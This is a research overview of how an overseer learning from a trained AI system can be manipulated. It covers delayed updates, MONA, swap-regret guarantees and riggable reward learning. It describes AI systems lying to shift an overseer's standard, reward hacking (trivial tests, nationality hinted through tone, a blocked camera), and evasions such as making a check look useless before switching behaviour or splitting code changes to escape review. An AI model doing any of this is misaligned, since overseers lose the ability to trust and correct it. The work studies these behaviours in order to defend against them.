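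Delay reduces the system's lies without eliminating them, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate small lies. In the pricing problem, a seller facing an honest buyer can find the buyer's fixed value to within 0.001 with ten questions, each of which halves the range of possible values. Against a patient buyer, Haghtalab and colleagues allow for a false answer when the price is close to the true value, so the seller discards only a quarter of the range after each question. The seller then sells at an older, safe price, which is zero during the first wait, until the delay is long enough to make a bigger lie unprofitable. By their formula, the search takes 25 questions and about 1,800 rounds at g = 0.9, or about 23,600 rounds at g = 0.99.

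Haghtalab and colleagues measure the learner's overall loss by its regret, here its total shortfall compared with playing the best fixed strategy against a system that always best-responds. The table shows how the regret bounds grow with the number of rounds T and the horizon H, omitting constants and some logarithms.

| Problem | Short-sighted system | Patient system |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting n targets from an attacker | n log T | n (log T + H) |
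| Pricing when the buyer's value varies | √T | √T + H |
| Classifying people who can change d features | √d · T^(3/4) | H^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4) |

For attackers and buyers, patience adds a separate term to the bound, which matters less as the interaction gets longer. In classification, patience multiplies the whole bound, by about 5.6 for a horizon of 1,000 rounds. The classifier uses the same kind of trial-and-error update as the slow decision-maker of Zrnic and colleagues, split into D copies that take turns. This extends their result to systems that look ahead, provided the learner eventually learns the true label of each case. For finite games in general, the bound is far weaker and rises steeply with the number of actions the learner has.

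These results assume that the learner knows g. If it doesn't, Haghtalab and colleagues run several copies of the learner with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each copy narrows a range of possible answers, and the learner ignores the faster copies when their ranges conflict with those of the slower ones. This method weakens the guarantee by roughly a factor of log T in the attacker problem, and it also works for pricing. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a learner could avoid this loss. But if the system's horizon is longer than the whole interaction, no copy is slow enough.

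### How much patience a learner can tolerate

Amin and colleagues earlier found that a seller can also protect itself by reacting very little to each refusal. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) whenever the buyer refuses, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only 0.1 percent, which is rarely worth the lost purchase to the buyer. For a good worth 0.5 to the buyer, their upper bound on the seller's loss is about 4 percent of the possible revenue if the buyer's horizon is 10 rounds and about 40 percent if it is 100. At 1,000 rounds the bound exceeds the total revenue. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no rule in a broad family of such price-cutting rules can keep regret below the order of √T. It also gives a different rule whose regret is within a factor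 of about log T of the lowest possible.

No selling rule can stop the seller's loss from depending on the buyer's patience. Amin and colleagues proved that every rule's worst-case loss, compared with the revenue from a truthful buyer, is at least proportional to the buyer's horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount, the horizon is as long as the interaction, and the seller keeps losing a constant share of its revenue however long it learns. The delay bound therefore fails near g = 1 because of a real limit, at least in pricing.

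### Learning from a fully patient system

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related result, the No Learning Theorem. If a buyer has a fixed private value and is as patient as the seller, no pricing policy that adapts to the buyer's answers earns more on average than the best single price repeated in every round. This holds even if the seller knows how likely each value is. The proof turns any adaptive policy into a one-round sale. The seller asks for the buyer's value, works out how a buyer with that value would have acted over all the rounds, and applies the terms of one round picked at random. The buyer has no reason to lie, and the average revenue is the same. The economist Roger Myerson had already shown that no one-round sale to a single buyer earns more on average than the best fixed price.

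Albert and colleagues argue that this theorem is specific to pricing. In one of their examples, a buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller may randomise among these prices, and the buyer then decides based on the average. The best fixed policy is an average price of 35, which two of the three types accept, for an expected revenue of 23⅓ per round. Over two rounds, the seller does better by asking 61 first and dropping to an average of 35 only after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 + 35 = 70 by accepting twice, but only 61 by refusing once to get the lower price. That buyer therefore accepts both times, and expected revenue rises to 26⅙ per round.

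With three rounds, the same policy would fail, because the high-value buyer could refuse in the first round, buy cheaply in the next two and gain 122, compared with 105 for accepting throughout. The general proof avoids this by having the leader use what it has learned only in the last round. To benefit from a false impression there, a follower would have to act against its own interest in all the earlier rounds. This longest possible delay protects against a fully patient follower, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement over the best fixed strategy, and an improvement confined to one round may be small.

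The construction requires a group of possible followers who respond differently from the rest to the best fixed strategy, and for whom the leader would choose a different strategy. In randomly generated games with five actions per player, the researchers found such a group in 40 of 100 games with two types of follower and in 71 of 100 with five types. Policies optimised for the whole interaction can gain more than the proof guarantees. In random games with two types and payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader's average payoff rose from 0.90 in a single round to 0.95 over three. But computing these policies exactly took about an hour for four rounds and didn't finish within three hours for five rounds.

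These findings are compatible with the lower bound of Amin and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Albert and colleagues compare the leader with one that never learns, whereas Amin and colleagues compare it with one that faces an honest follower. The second comparison is closer to the right one for an overseer. A leader can beat its best fixed strategy and still do worse, by a constant amount per round, than it would against an honest follower.

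The leader in Albert and colleagues' model also has advantages that few overseers share. It knows every possible type of follower, along with each type's payoffs and probability, and it can commit to its whole policy in advance. Without commitment, economists expect a ratchet effect, in which a firm produces less than it could so that the regulator doesn't demand more next year. Albert and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem by Balseiro, Kim and Russo that adapting brings no benefit to a leader that wants the best worst-case payoff. An overseer guarding against a system with unknown aims is probably closer to that kind of leader.

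### What sets a trained system's patience

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. The training objective contains a discount factor and usually covers one episode, such as a single coding task. If reward stops at the end of the episode, the system gets no reward for steering an overseer that updates only between episodes, and the developer can determine the necessary delay from the training set-up.

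The effective horizon can be longer than the episode if selection among learners covers a longer period, as it did in the small test by Krueger and colleagues. A developer who chooses between versions of a model after months of use may also be selecting over those months.

A system may also have goals that no training reward directly encourages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may game its rewards in ways that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage. If such a goal extends past the episode, we can't infer the system's patience from the episode's length. Regularly replacing models doesn't necessarily limit their patience either. The chance of being replaced acts like a discount on future payoffs for a system that cares only about its own payoffs, but not for one that also values what its successors will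 achieve.

### Training the system to be short-sighted

Farquhar and colleagues propose shortening the system's horizon rather than slowing the overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each action only for its immediate result and for the overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. This amounts to setting g to 0, at which the delay bound is zero even without extra delay. The system can still learn to plan, but it learns only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, including later approvals. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

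They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both methods:

- A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases and then code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- The same model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor rarely objected. Changing the nationality sharply reduced its score but had no effect on MONA's.
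- In a simple grid world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. With a long enough planning horizon, it blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward for both. The MONA agent did not.

The coding test comes closest to steering an overseer, because the model's first step set the standard for its second. But it lasted only two steps, and none of the environments had an overseer that kept learning from one episode to the next. The support for MONA with such an overseer comes from the theorem about incentives.

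The source of the approval also matters. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from each summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though its training was still short-sighted. Approval that depends on outcomes can therefore bring back the behaviour that MONA is meant to prevent. This makes it awkward for an overseer to learn from results, since it has to keep the results of an action out of the reward for that action.

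MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs. Its main drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which expert players at first thought was a blunder. In the grid world, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well when the overseer's foresight was noisier. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

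## What is proved about fixed learning rules and manipulation

Delaying updates protects an overseer only if the overseer can put an upper limit on the system's patience. Other theorems don't require such a limit. They concern a learner that follows a fixed learning rule and an opponent that knows the rule and plans for the whole interaction, weighting every round equally. In oversight, the overseer would be the learner and the trained system the opponent. The theorems identify the rules under which the opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a single strategy.

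### Regret and swap regret

Suppose the opponent plays action a_t in round t, the learner plays b_t, and the learner receives u(a_t, b_t). After T rounds, the learner's regret is

max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

where both sums run over all rounds. The first sum is what the learner would have earned from the best single action, against the same actions by the opponent. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

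max over π of Σ u(a_t, π(b_t)) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Here π is a list that gives one replacement for every action, such as "C in place of B, everything else unchanged". A learner has no regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero as the interaction gets longer, and no swap regret if its swap regret divided by T does.

For example, suppose a reviewer has three checks and uses one each week. The table gives the number of defects each check would catch per week.

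| Check | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

The reviewer uses A for three weeks and then B for three weeks, and catches 6 + 3 = 9 defects. Using only A would have caught 6 defects, only B 3, and only C 9, so the reviewer's regret is zero. But using C in place of B would have caught 6 + 9 = 15, so the swap regret is 6. Swap regret is never smaller than regret, because π can also replace every action with the same one.

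### Rules that play whatever has done best so far

Many common learning rules add up what each action would have earned in the past and favour the action with the highest total. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a class of such rules called mean-based. If one action's total is behind another's by more than γT, a mean-based rule plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows. The class includes:

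- multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × its total), where η is the learning rate;
- follow the perturbed leader, which adds a random bonus to each total and plays the action with the highest sum;
- EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.

These rules are also no-regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret of multiplicative weights over T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.02. The learner has to choose its actions at random, because an opponent who can predict the next action with certainty may be able to make that action earn 0 and every other action earn 1, which leaves the learner with an average regret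 of at least 1/2.

A reward model that developers retrain on all the data collected so far resembles a mean-based learner, because old data keep their weight after the system's behaviour has changed.

### Any no-regret learner can be led

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent can get nearly its full Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner then faces the same strategy each time and settles on its best response.

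The one difficulty is that the Stackelberg strategy may leave the learner indifferent between several actions. To break the tie, the opponent mixes in, with a small probability δ, a second strategy against which the action it wants is better for the learner by at least κ. Every round in which the learner chooses a different action then adds at least δκ to its regret, so a no-regret learner can do so in only a vanishing share of rounds. The opponent loses an amount proportional to δ, which it can make as small as it likes. This second strategy exists if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well.

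The opponent needs to know the learner's payoffs to find its Stackelberg strategy, but not which no-regret rule the learner uses.

### How an opponent exploits a long memory

The opponent can sometimes do better than this against a mean-based learner by changing its behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues show this in a game where the learner has three actions. Each cell of the table lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

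| Opponent plays | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 stands for a small positive number, which in the original shrinks as the interaction gets longer.)

The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, and no fixed strategy gives it a positive average payoff. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no action by the learner gives the opponent more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

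The opponent now plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the learner starts with Left and then always plays the action with the highest total so far. The totals are what each action would have earned the learner by the end of each stage.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid, Right | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
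| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

The opponent averages 0.9 per round, and this approaches 1 as the small payoff of 0.1 shrinks. Proper mean-based rules move their probabilities gradually instead of switching at once, but over a long interaction the opponent's average is the same. The opponent can use one schedule against all of them without watching what the learner does.

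From round 501 on, Mid would earn the learner 1 point per round. But Mid lost 500 points while the opponent was playing Top, and recovering them takes the whole second half. Right's total stays at 0, so Right looks better than Mid until the end. The opponent loses nothing by playing Top in the first half, and does so to lower Mid's total.

An overseer could end up in this position if Mid were a demanding check. As long as the system behaves in one way, the check raises only false alarms and its record gets worse, so the overseer stops using it. The system then switches to behaviour that the check would have caught.

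The learner's regret in this example is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. A developer who monitored only the overseer's regret would see nothing wrong. The swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 more than Right in each of the last 450 rounds. Against an opponent that played Bottom from the start, the same learner would soon have settled on Mid and earned about 1 per round.

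The result grew out of work on auctions. Braverman, Mao and others had shown in 2018 that a seller can take the entire value of the goods from a buyer who bids by a mean-based rule.

### Why low swap regret limits the opponent

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent's average payoff against a no-swap-regret learner can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most an amount that goes to zero as the interaction gets longer.

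The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the frequencies of the opponent's actions form a mixed strategy. If Right is a best response to this mixture, the opponent could have committed to the mixture in advance and had the learner respond with Right, so the opponent's average payoff in these rounds is at most the Stackelberg value. If Right is not a best response, the learner would have gained by switching to a better action in all these rounds, and that gain is part of its swap regret. A no-swap-regret learner can therefore make such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds.

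Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns a no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule. The learner runs one copy of the original rule for each action. The copy for Right recommends what to play in place of Right, and it weights each round's payoffs by the probability that the learner played Right. The learner then chooses action probabilities that stay the same when each copy redistributes its action's probability according to its recommendation.

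In the three-action game, the copy for Right has recorded little when the learner first switches to Right, so Mid's old losses hardly count. Mid soon looks better than Right, and the opponent then gets −2 per round for playing Bottom.

In two kinds of game, an ordinary no-regret rule is enough. The first is any game in which the learner has only two actions. Apart from changing nothing, a list of replacements can then only turn everything into the first action, turn everything into the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two, so if neither of those grows in proportion to T, the gain from the exchange can't either.

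The second kind is a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner earns at least as much per round as it would have earned by best-responding to the opponent's average behaviour, minus an amount that shrinks to zero over time. The opponent therefore gets at most its Stackelberg value plus that amount.

Both conditions hold in matching pennies, but naive learners still lost 0.20 per round to shapers. Against any sequence of coins, either always showing heads or always showing tails at least breaks even, so those learners had an average regret of at least 0.20. A no-regret rule would have prevented this loss in the long run.

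### No other no-regret rules are safe

Low swap regret is also necessary to keep an opponent from earning much more than its Stackelberg value. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a rule can incur swap regret R over some sequence of T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than T times its Stackelberg value. Their construction gives the opponent 2^N actions if the learner has N.

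Later work showed that changing only the opponent's payoffs is enough. It uses the idea of a learning rule's menu, from *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024). The share of rounds in which the players choose each pair of actions determines both players' average payoffs. A rule's menu contains every combination of these shares that an opponent can bring about in the long run. By adopting a rule, the learner in effect lets the opponent choose from its menu.

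The menu of a no-swap-regret rule contains only mixtures of outcomes in which the learner best-responds. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) explains why, if a rule's menu contains any other outcome, some opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value. The mixtures of best-response outcomes form a convex set, so a flat surface can separate the set from any point outside it. The surface corresponds to payoffs under which this opponent prefers the outside point to everything in the set.

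The theorem covers every aim the opponent might have. An overseer that knew the system's aim could perhaps use a simpler rule safely. If the overseer doesn't know the aim, the only no-regret rules that protect it in every case are those without swap regret.

#### What the learner itself earns

A limit on the opponent's payoff doesn't necessarily help the learner. The 2024 paper by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore compares rules by what the learner earns when the opponent responds optimally to them. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent and more against at least one. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

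In large classes of games, some other rule dominates multiplicative weights. Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, and all of them have the same menu, so the learner's choice among them makes no difference to either player in the long run.

But there are infinitely many other Pareto-optimal rules, and the rule that dominates multiplicative weights often has swap regret. The paper also cites work on contracts in which both sides earn more if the learner uses a rule that the opponent can manipulate. Similarly, in the prediction problems of Zrnic and colleagues, the decision-maker did better when the agents led. If a learner has a good guess about its opponent's aims, it can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit both. An overseer that did this would be relying on its guess, because an opponent with different aims could exploit each added outcome.

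### How slowly the protection can arrive

The theorem about no-swap-regret learners holds in the limit of a long interaction. In a finite interaction, the opponent's average payoff can exceed its Stackelberg value by up to C × r, where r is the learner's average swap regret and C depends on the game. Hartline gives an example in which C can be arbitrarily large. The opponent gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small amount ε if it plays Right and the opponent plays Up, and 0 otherwise.

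The Stackelberg value is 0 because the learner's best response to any use of Up is Right. But if the opponent plays Up with probability p and the learner stays with Left, then each round the opponent gains p and the learner's regret is pε. An average swap regret of r therefore lets the opponent gain r/ε, which gives C = 1/ε.

We can combine this with Hartline's bound on the average swap regret of a refined version of the k-copies construction, which is 2√(k ln k / T) for payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner's rule is set up for payoffs of up to 1, as it would have to be if other parts of the game had larger payoffs. Guaranteeing that the opponent gains less than 0.1 per round then takes about 5.5 million rounds. After 11,429 rounds, the number of code reviews in Yu and colleagues' data, the bound still allows a gain of 2.2, which is more than the game makes possible.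 With ε = 0.1, about 55,000 rounds are enough. These are upper limits, and a real opponent may gain much less.

The protection is slow in this example because playing Left against Up lowers the learner's payoff by at most 0.01 per round, which is only a weak signal that something is wrong. If the learner's payoffs are accurate, the delay does it little harm. The delay would matter for an overseer whose measured payoff understates the damage, for example if a security flaw were counted as a minor defect.

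### Private information and decisions in several steps

In the theorems so far, each player picks an action from a list. In a Bayesian game, the learner also receives private information, called its type or context, before it acts. For example, a reviewer might know how important a piece of code is to the company when the coding agent doesn't.

Running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each context does not always protect the learner. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which the opponent still earns more than its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round.

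Part of the difficulty is that swap regret no longer has a single meaning. Suppose there are two contexts and two actions, and the learner plays each action half the time in both contexts. This could be an equal mixture of two plans that each use the same action in both contexts, or of two plans that each use a different action in each context. Replacing one plan with another has different effects in the two cases, though the learner's behaviour in each context is the same.

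Mansour and colleagues defined polytope swap regret, which uses whichever breakdown into plans gives the learner the least regret. They proved that keeping it low is sufficient to hold the opponent to its Stackelberg value. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that keeping a different measure, profile swap regret, low is both necessary and sufficient. This measure breaks down the average record of both players' choices instead of the learner's choices in each round. Their result also covers extensive-form games, in which players take several actions in sequence, as in poker or bargaining.

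The paper gives an efficient learning rule that meets this condition, with an average profile swap regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. A developer could therefore give an overseer a protected rule, but have no efficient general way to check from another overseer's logs how far that overseer's decisions depart from such a rule.

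The condition also depends on what the learner can see. If it observes the opponent's actions, low profile swap regret is the right condition, but if it sees only what each of its own options would have earned, it has to meet the stricter condition of low polytope swap regret.

### How hard the best manipulation is to find

An overseer with a simple rule might still be safe if a good manipulation were very difficult to work out. Deng and colleagues showed that the best schedule against a mean-based learner corresponds to a path through the space of the learner's running totals, since these totals practically determine its next action. They left open how to find the best path.

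Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a limit for multiplicative weights, a common learning rule. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm with running time polynomial in T can always find a schedule against this rule that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to mean-based rules in general, provided γ shrinks fast enough. The result holds even if the opponent may randomise in every round.

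The proof builds games out of networks of points. Each point has a learner action that rewards the opponent, but only after the opponent has spent many rounds raising that action's total. The opponent then collects its reward while the total falls again. If the opponent has prepared two connected points, the learner switches to other actions instead. The opponent's best plan therefore requires finding a large set of points with no connections between them, which is hard to do even approximately. As in the three-action game, each step of the plan has a period of preparation followed by a period of reward.

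These results offer an overseer little protection. They concern the hardest games, whose size grows with the length of the interaction, whereas the three-action game needs only one change of behaviour. Assos and colleagues list several cases with efficient solutions, including games with two actions per player, certain auctions and contracts, and learners with a small memory. The results also concern plans close to the best possible, but a trained system does harm with any plan that gives it more reward than not steering. The shapers that Lu and colleagues trained found such plans by trial and error.

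In zero-sum games, the opponent gains little by planning ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if it best-responds to the learner's current probabilities, its total payoff is lower than the best plan's by at most the bound on the learner's regret.

### What an overseer could still lose

A no-swap-regret rule limits the opponent to a leader's payoff, but the follower can still lose from being steered. In the game with x and y, a system that plays x = 1/2 in every round reduces any no-regret overseer to the follower's payoff of 1/16, compared with 1/9 against a system that doesn't steer. The overseer best-responds every time, so it has no swap regret and the theorem's guarantee holds, but the guarantee doesn't prevent this loss.

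The seller who learned to charge 0.10 for a good worth 0.80 has no swap regret either. Regret and swap regret both hold the opponent's behaviour fixed, so neither measure reflects that the buyer refused higher prices only to influence the seller. In these theorems, "non-manipulable" therefore means only that the opponent can't do better by varying its strategy over time than by committing to the best fixed one.

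This also explains how these theorems can hold against a fully patient opponent even though delay offers no protection against one. The results on delay compare the learner's earnings with what it would get as a leader facing an honest follower, whereas the results on swap regret only guarantee that it loses no more than a follower would. That guarantee is a large benefit in the three-action game, where it reduces the opponent's average from about 0.9 to 0. To do better than a follower, an overseer would have to commit to a standard that doesn't change in response to the system's behaviour.

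The theorems also assume that both players' payoffs and options stay the same. An overseer's situation changes whenever developers replace the model or give it new kinds of work, and the slowest guarantees may take far more rounds to hold than occur while any one model is in use.

Most importantly, the learner must observe its true payoffs. Mansour and colleagues assume that after each round the learner can work out what every action would have earned. The results of Deng and colleagues also hold if the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, but learning then takes longer. With ten actions, Hartline's bounds require about 17 times as many rounds for the same average regret.

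An overseer may not even see its true payoffs. Suppose reading a pull request closely takes a reviewer effort worth 0.1 and catches every defect, while skimming takes no effort and catches none. The agent has started to send hasty code, and 30 percent of its requests contain a defect that does the company 1 unit of harm if missed. The true average payoffs are −0.1 for close reading and −0.3 for skimming. But if nobody traces the defects back to the review, the reviewer records 0 for skimming. A reviewer following a no-swap-regret rule will then skim almost every request, with a measured swap regret close to zero and a true swap regret of about 0.2 per round. No rule for learning from the recorded payoffs can correct this, because the records are wrong.

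EXP3's method for handling missing observations suggests a partial remedy. EXP3 divides each payoff it observes by the probability of having observed it, which makes its estimates correct on average. A company could similarly examine a random 5 percent of skimmed requests thoroughly and multiply the losses it finds there by 20. This makes the estimates noisier and the learning slower, and it works only if the thorough examination finds the defects and the agent can't tell which requests the company will examine.

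## Committing to a rule, and rules the trained system cannot influence

To do better than a follower, an overseer must commit to something before the system acts. It might commit to a judgement, such as reading every line of every pull request, or to a learning procedure, which lets the standard change only in ways settled in advance. The sampling rules of MIL-STD-105D and no-swap-regret rules are both commitments to a learning procedure. A stricter commitment is to a procedure whose result the system cannot influence, because the standard responds only to facts that the system's actions leave unchanged. For example, a reviewer might learn what the code must do from contracts that customers signed before the coding agent started work.

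### Seeing and believing a commitment

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that the ability to bind oneself is a form of bargaining power. Suppose a car is worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer and 7,000 to its owner. The buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party 3,000 dollars if she gives the owner more than 7,500. With the penalty, any higher price would cost her more than the car is worth to her, so the owner does best to accept 7,500. The buyer has gained by making some of her own options worse. But if the owner doesn't know about the contract, he may hold out for 9,000, and there will be no sale.

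The same problem arises in the game with x and y. The overseer gets the leader's payoff of 1/8 only if the system believes its commitment to y = 1/2 and picks x = 1/4. But once the system has picked 1/4, the overseer could raise its payoff to about 0.141 by switching to y = 3/8. A system that expects the switch has no reason to pick 1/4. If it plays 1/3 and the overseer sticks to y = 1/2, the overseer gets only 1/12, less than the 1/9 it would get without a commitment.

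Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A developer can reduce its freedom of action by building the review rule into software that no reviewer can override, and change its payoffs by agreeing to pay a penalty for every skipped review.

A system in training can adapt to a fixed rule without believing anything, because training reinforces whatever scores well under the rule. Belief matters when a model carries assumptions about its grader into new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might go to great lengths to make certain unit tests pass, then turn to something else if it came to believe that the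 tests no longer counted. Announcing a rule to a reward-seeker therefore helps only if the model believes the announcement. The paper measures reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and observing how its behaviour changes. A model that adopts the coding style the grader rewards is not necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may have inferred that the user wants that style too.

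### Learning a commitment from experience

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that keeps to one strategy, possibly randomized, but cannot announce it. The follower responds to how often the leader has taken each action so far. In the main example, the leader is a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian with probability p. The pedestrian gets 1 for crossing, whatever the car does. It gets 2 for waiting if the car stops and 0 if the car drives on. The car gets 0 if it stops, 2 if it drives on while the pedestrian waits, and −8 if it drives on and has to brake for a crossing pedestrian.

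A pedestrian who knows p waits whenever p is above one half, so the car does best by stopping just over half the time, for an average of about 1. At the second meeting, though, the pedestrian has seen the car act only once. If the car drove on, which happens about half the time, the pedestrian expects it to drive on again and crosses, and the car averages −4. If it stopped, the pedestrian waits and the car averages 1. The car's overall average at the second meeting is −1.5.

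The same calculation for other values of p shows that the best strategy for the second meeting is to stop 90 percent of the time.

| Probability that the car stops | Car's average if the pedestrian knows it | Car's average at the second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Karabag and colleagues proved that, in several kinds of game, the leader's shortfall after k observations is at most proportional to 1/√k, so halving this bound takes four times as many observations. The bound is also lower for less random strategies. In their simulated driving study, the car did better against human participants when its strategy was less random, even though such strategies would have done worse against people who knew them exactly.

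Similarly, if an overseer checks a random share of the work, a system trained over many thousands of episodes will have adapted to the true checking rate, but one that has been checked only a few times may misjudge it. A rule that isn't random can also look random to the system. If a reviewer reads code closely whenever it handles payments, an agent that doesn't know which code handles payments sees only that some requests get a close reading.

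### The price of a fixed rule

A simple rule is easy to learn but also easy to evade. If a company closely reads only requests longer than 200 lines, an agent can split a hasty 1,000-line change into five requests of 200 lines. Closely reading a random tenth of all requests closes this loophole, but the system then needs more experience to learn the checking rate, and each request has a 90 percent chance of escaping close reading. Keeping the rule secret offers little lasting protection, because the system can find the gap during training through the rewards alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites evidence of a similar problem with reward models, in which a system optimises too hard against a learned reward and its measured performance stops reflecting its true performance.

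A fixed judgement also stays in place when it is wrong. Suppose the overseer commits to y = 1/2 in the game with x and y, and the 1 in the shared factor 1 − x − y then changes to another number a. The system responds with x = (a − 1/2)/2, and the overseer gets (a − 1/2)/4. At the Nash equilibrium of the changed game, it would get a²/9. The two payoffs are equal at a = 0.75. Below that, the overseer would have done better without the commitment, and at a = 0.5 it gets nothing from committing.

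The overseer could avoid this by committing to a procedure, such as estimating a every month and setting y = a/2, the leader's choice in the changed game. But if the estimate comes from the system's work, the system can distort it, just as the patient buyer distorted the seller's idea of the right price. The overseer needs a procedure that responds to real changes in a but not to apparent changes the system creates.

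### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines this requirement formally. It considers an agent that learns which reward function it should maximise while acting. In oversight, the agent is the trained system and the reward function is the standard the overseer ends up applying.

A history h is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and a policy π is a rule for choosing actions. An environment μ specifies how the world responds to each action, and a prior ξ gives the probability of each environment. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given the history. The expected reward function after h is

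e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction onwards, the average of e(h) over future histories is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if a fixed distribution P(R | μ) exists for each environment, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then affects the learned reward function only by providing evidence about which environment the agent is in.

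#### Choosing whom to ask

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and R_D gives a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor, which is harder. The mother would say "banker" with probability 0.8 and the father with probability 0.3.

| Policy | Expected reward function | Expected reward |
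|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 0.8 R_B + 0.2 R_D | 8.2 |
| Ask the father | 0.3 R_B + 0.7 R_D | 3.7 |

The expected reward function depends on whom the child asks, so the process is riggable. A child who maximises expected reward asks the mother, whether or not she is the better judge, because her answer is more likely to set an easy goal. A coding agent that could choose between two reviewers would have the same incentive.

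If asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty under both reward functions, asking her yields 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. The child still asks her, because the expected reward is 7.2, compared with 3.7 for asking the father. The paper calls this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that according to every candidate reward function, every possible outcome of the chosen policy is worse than every possible outcome of some other policy.

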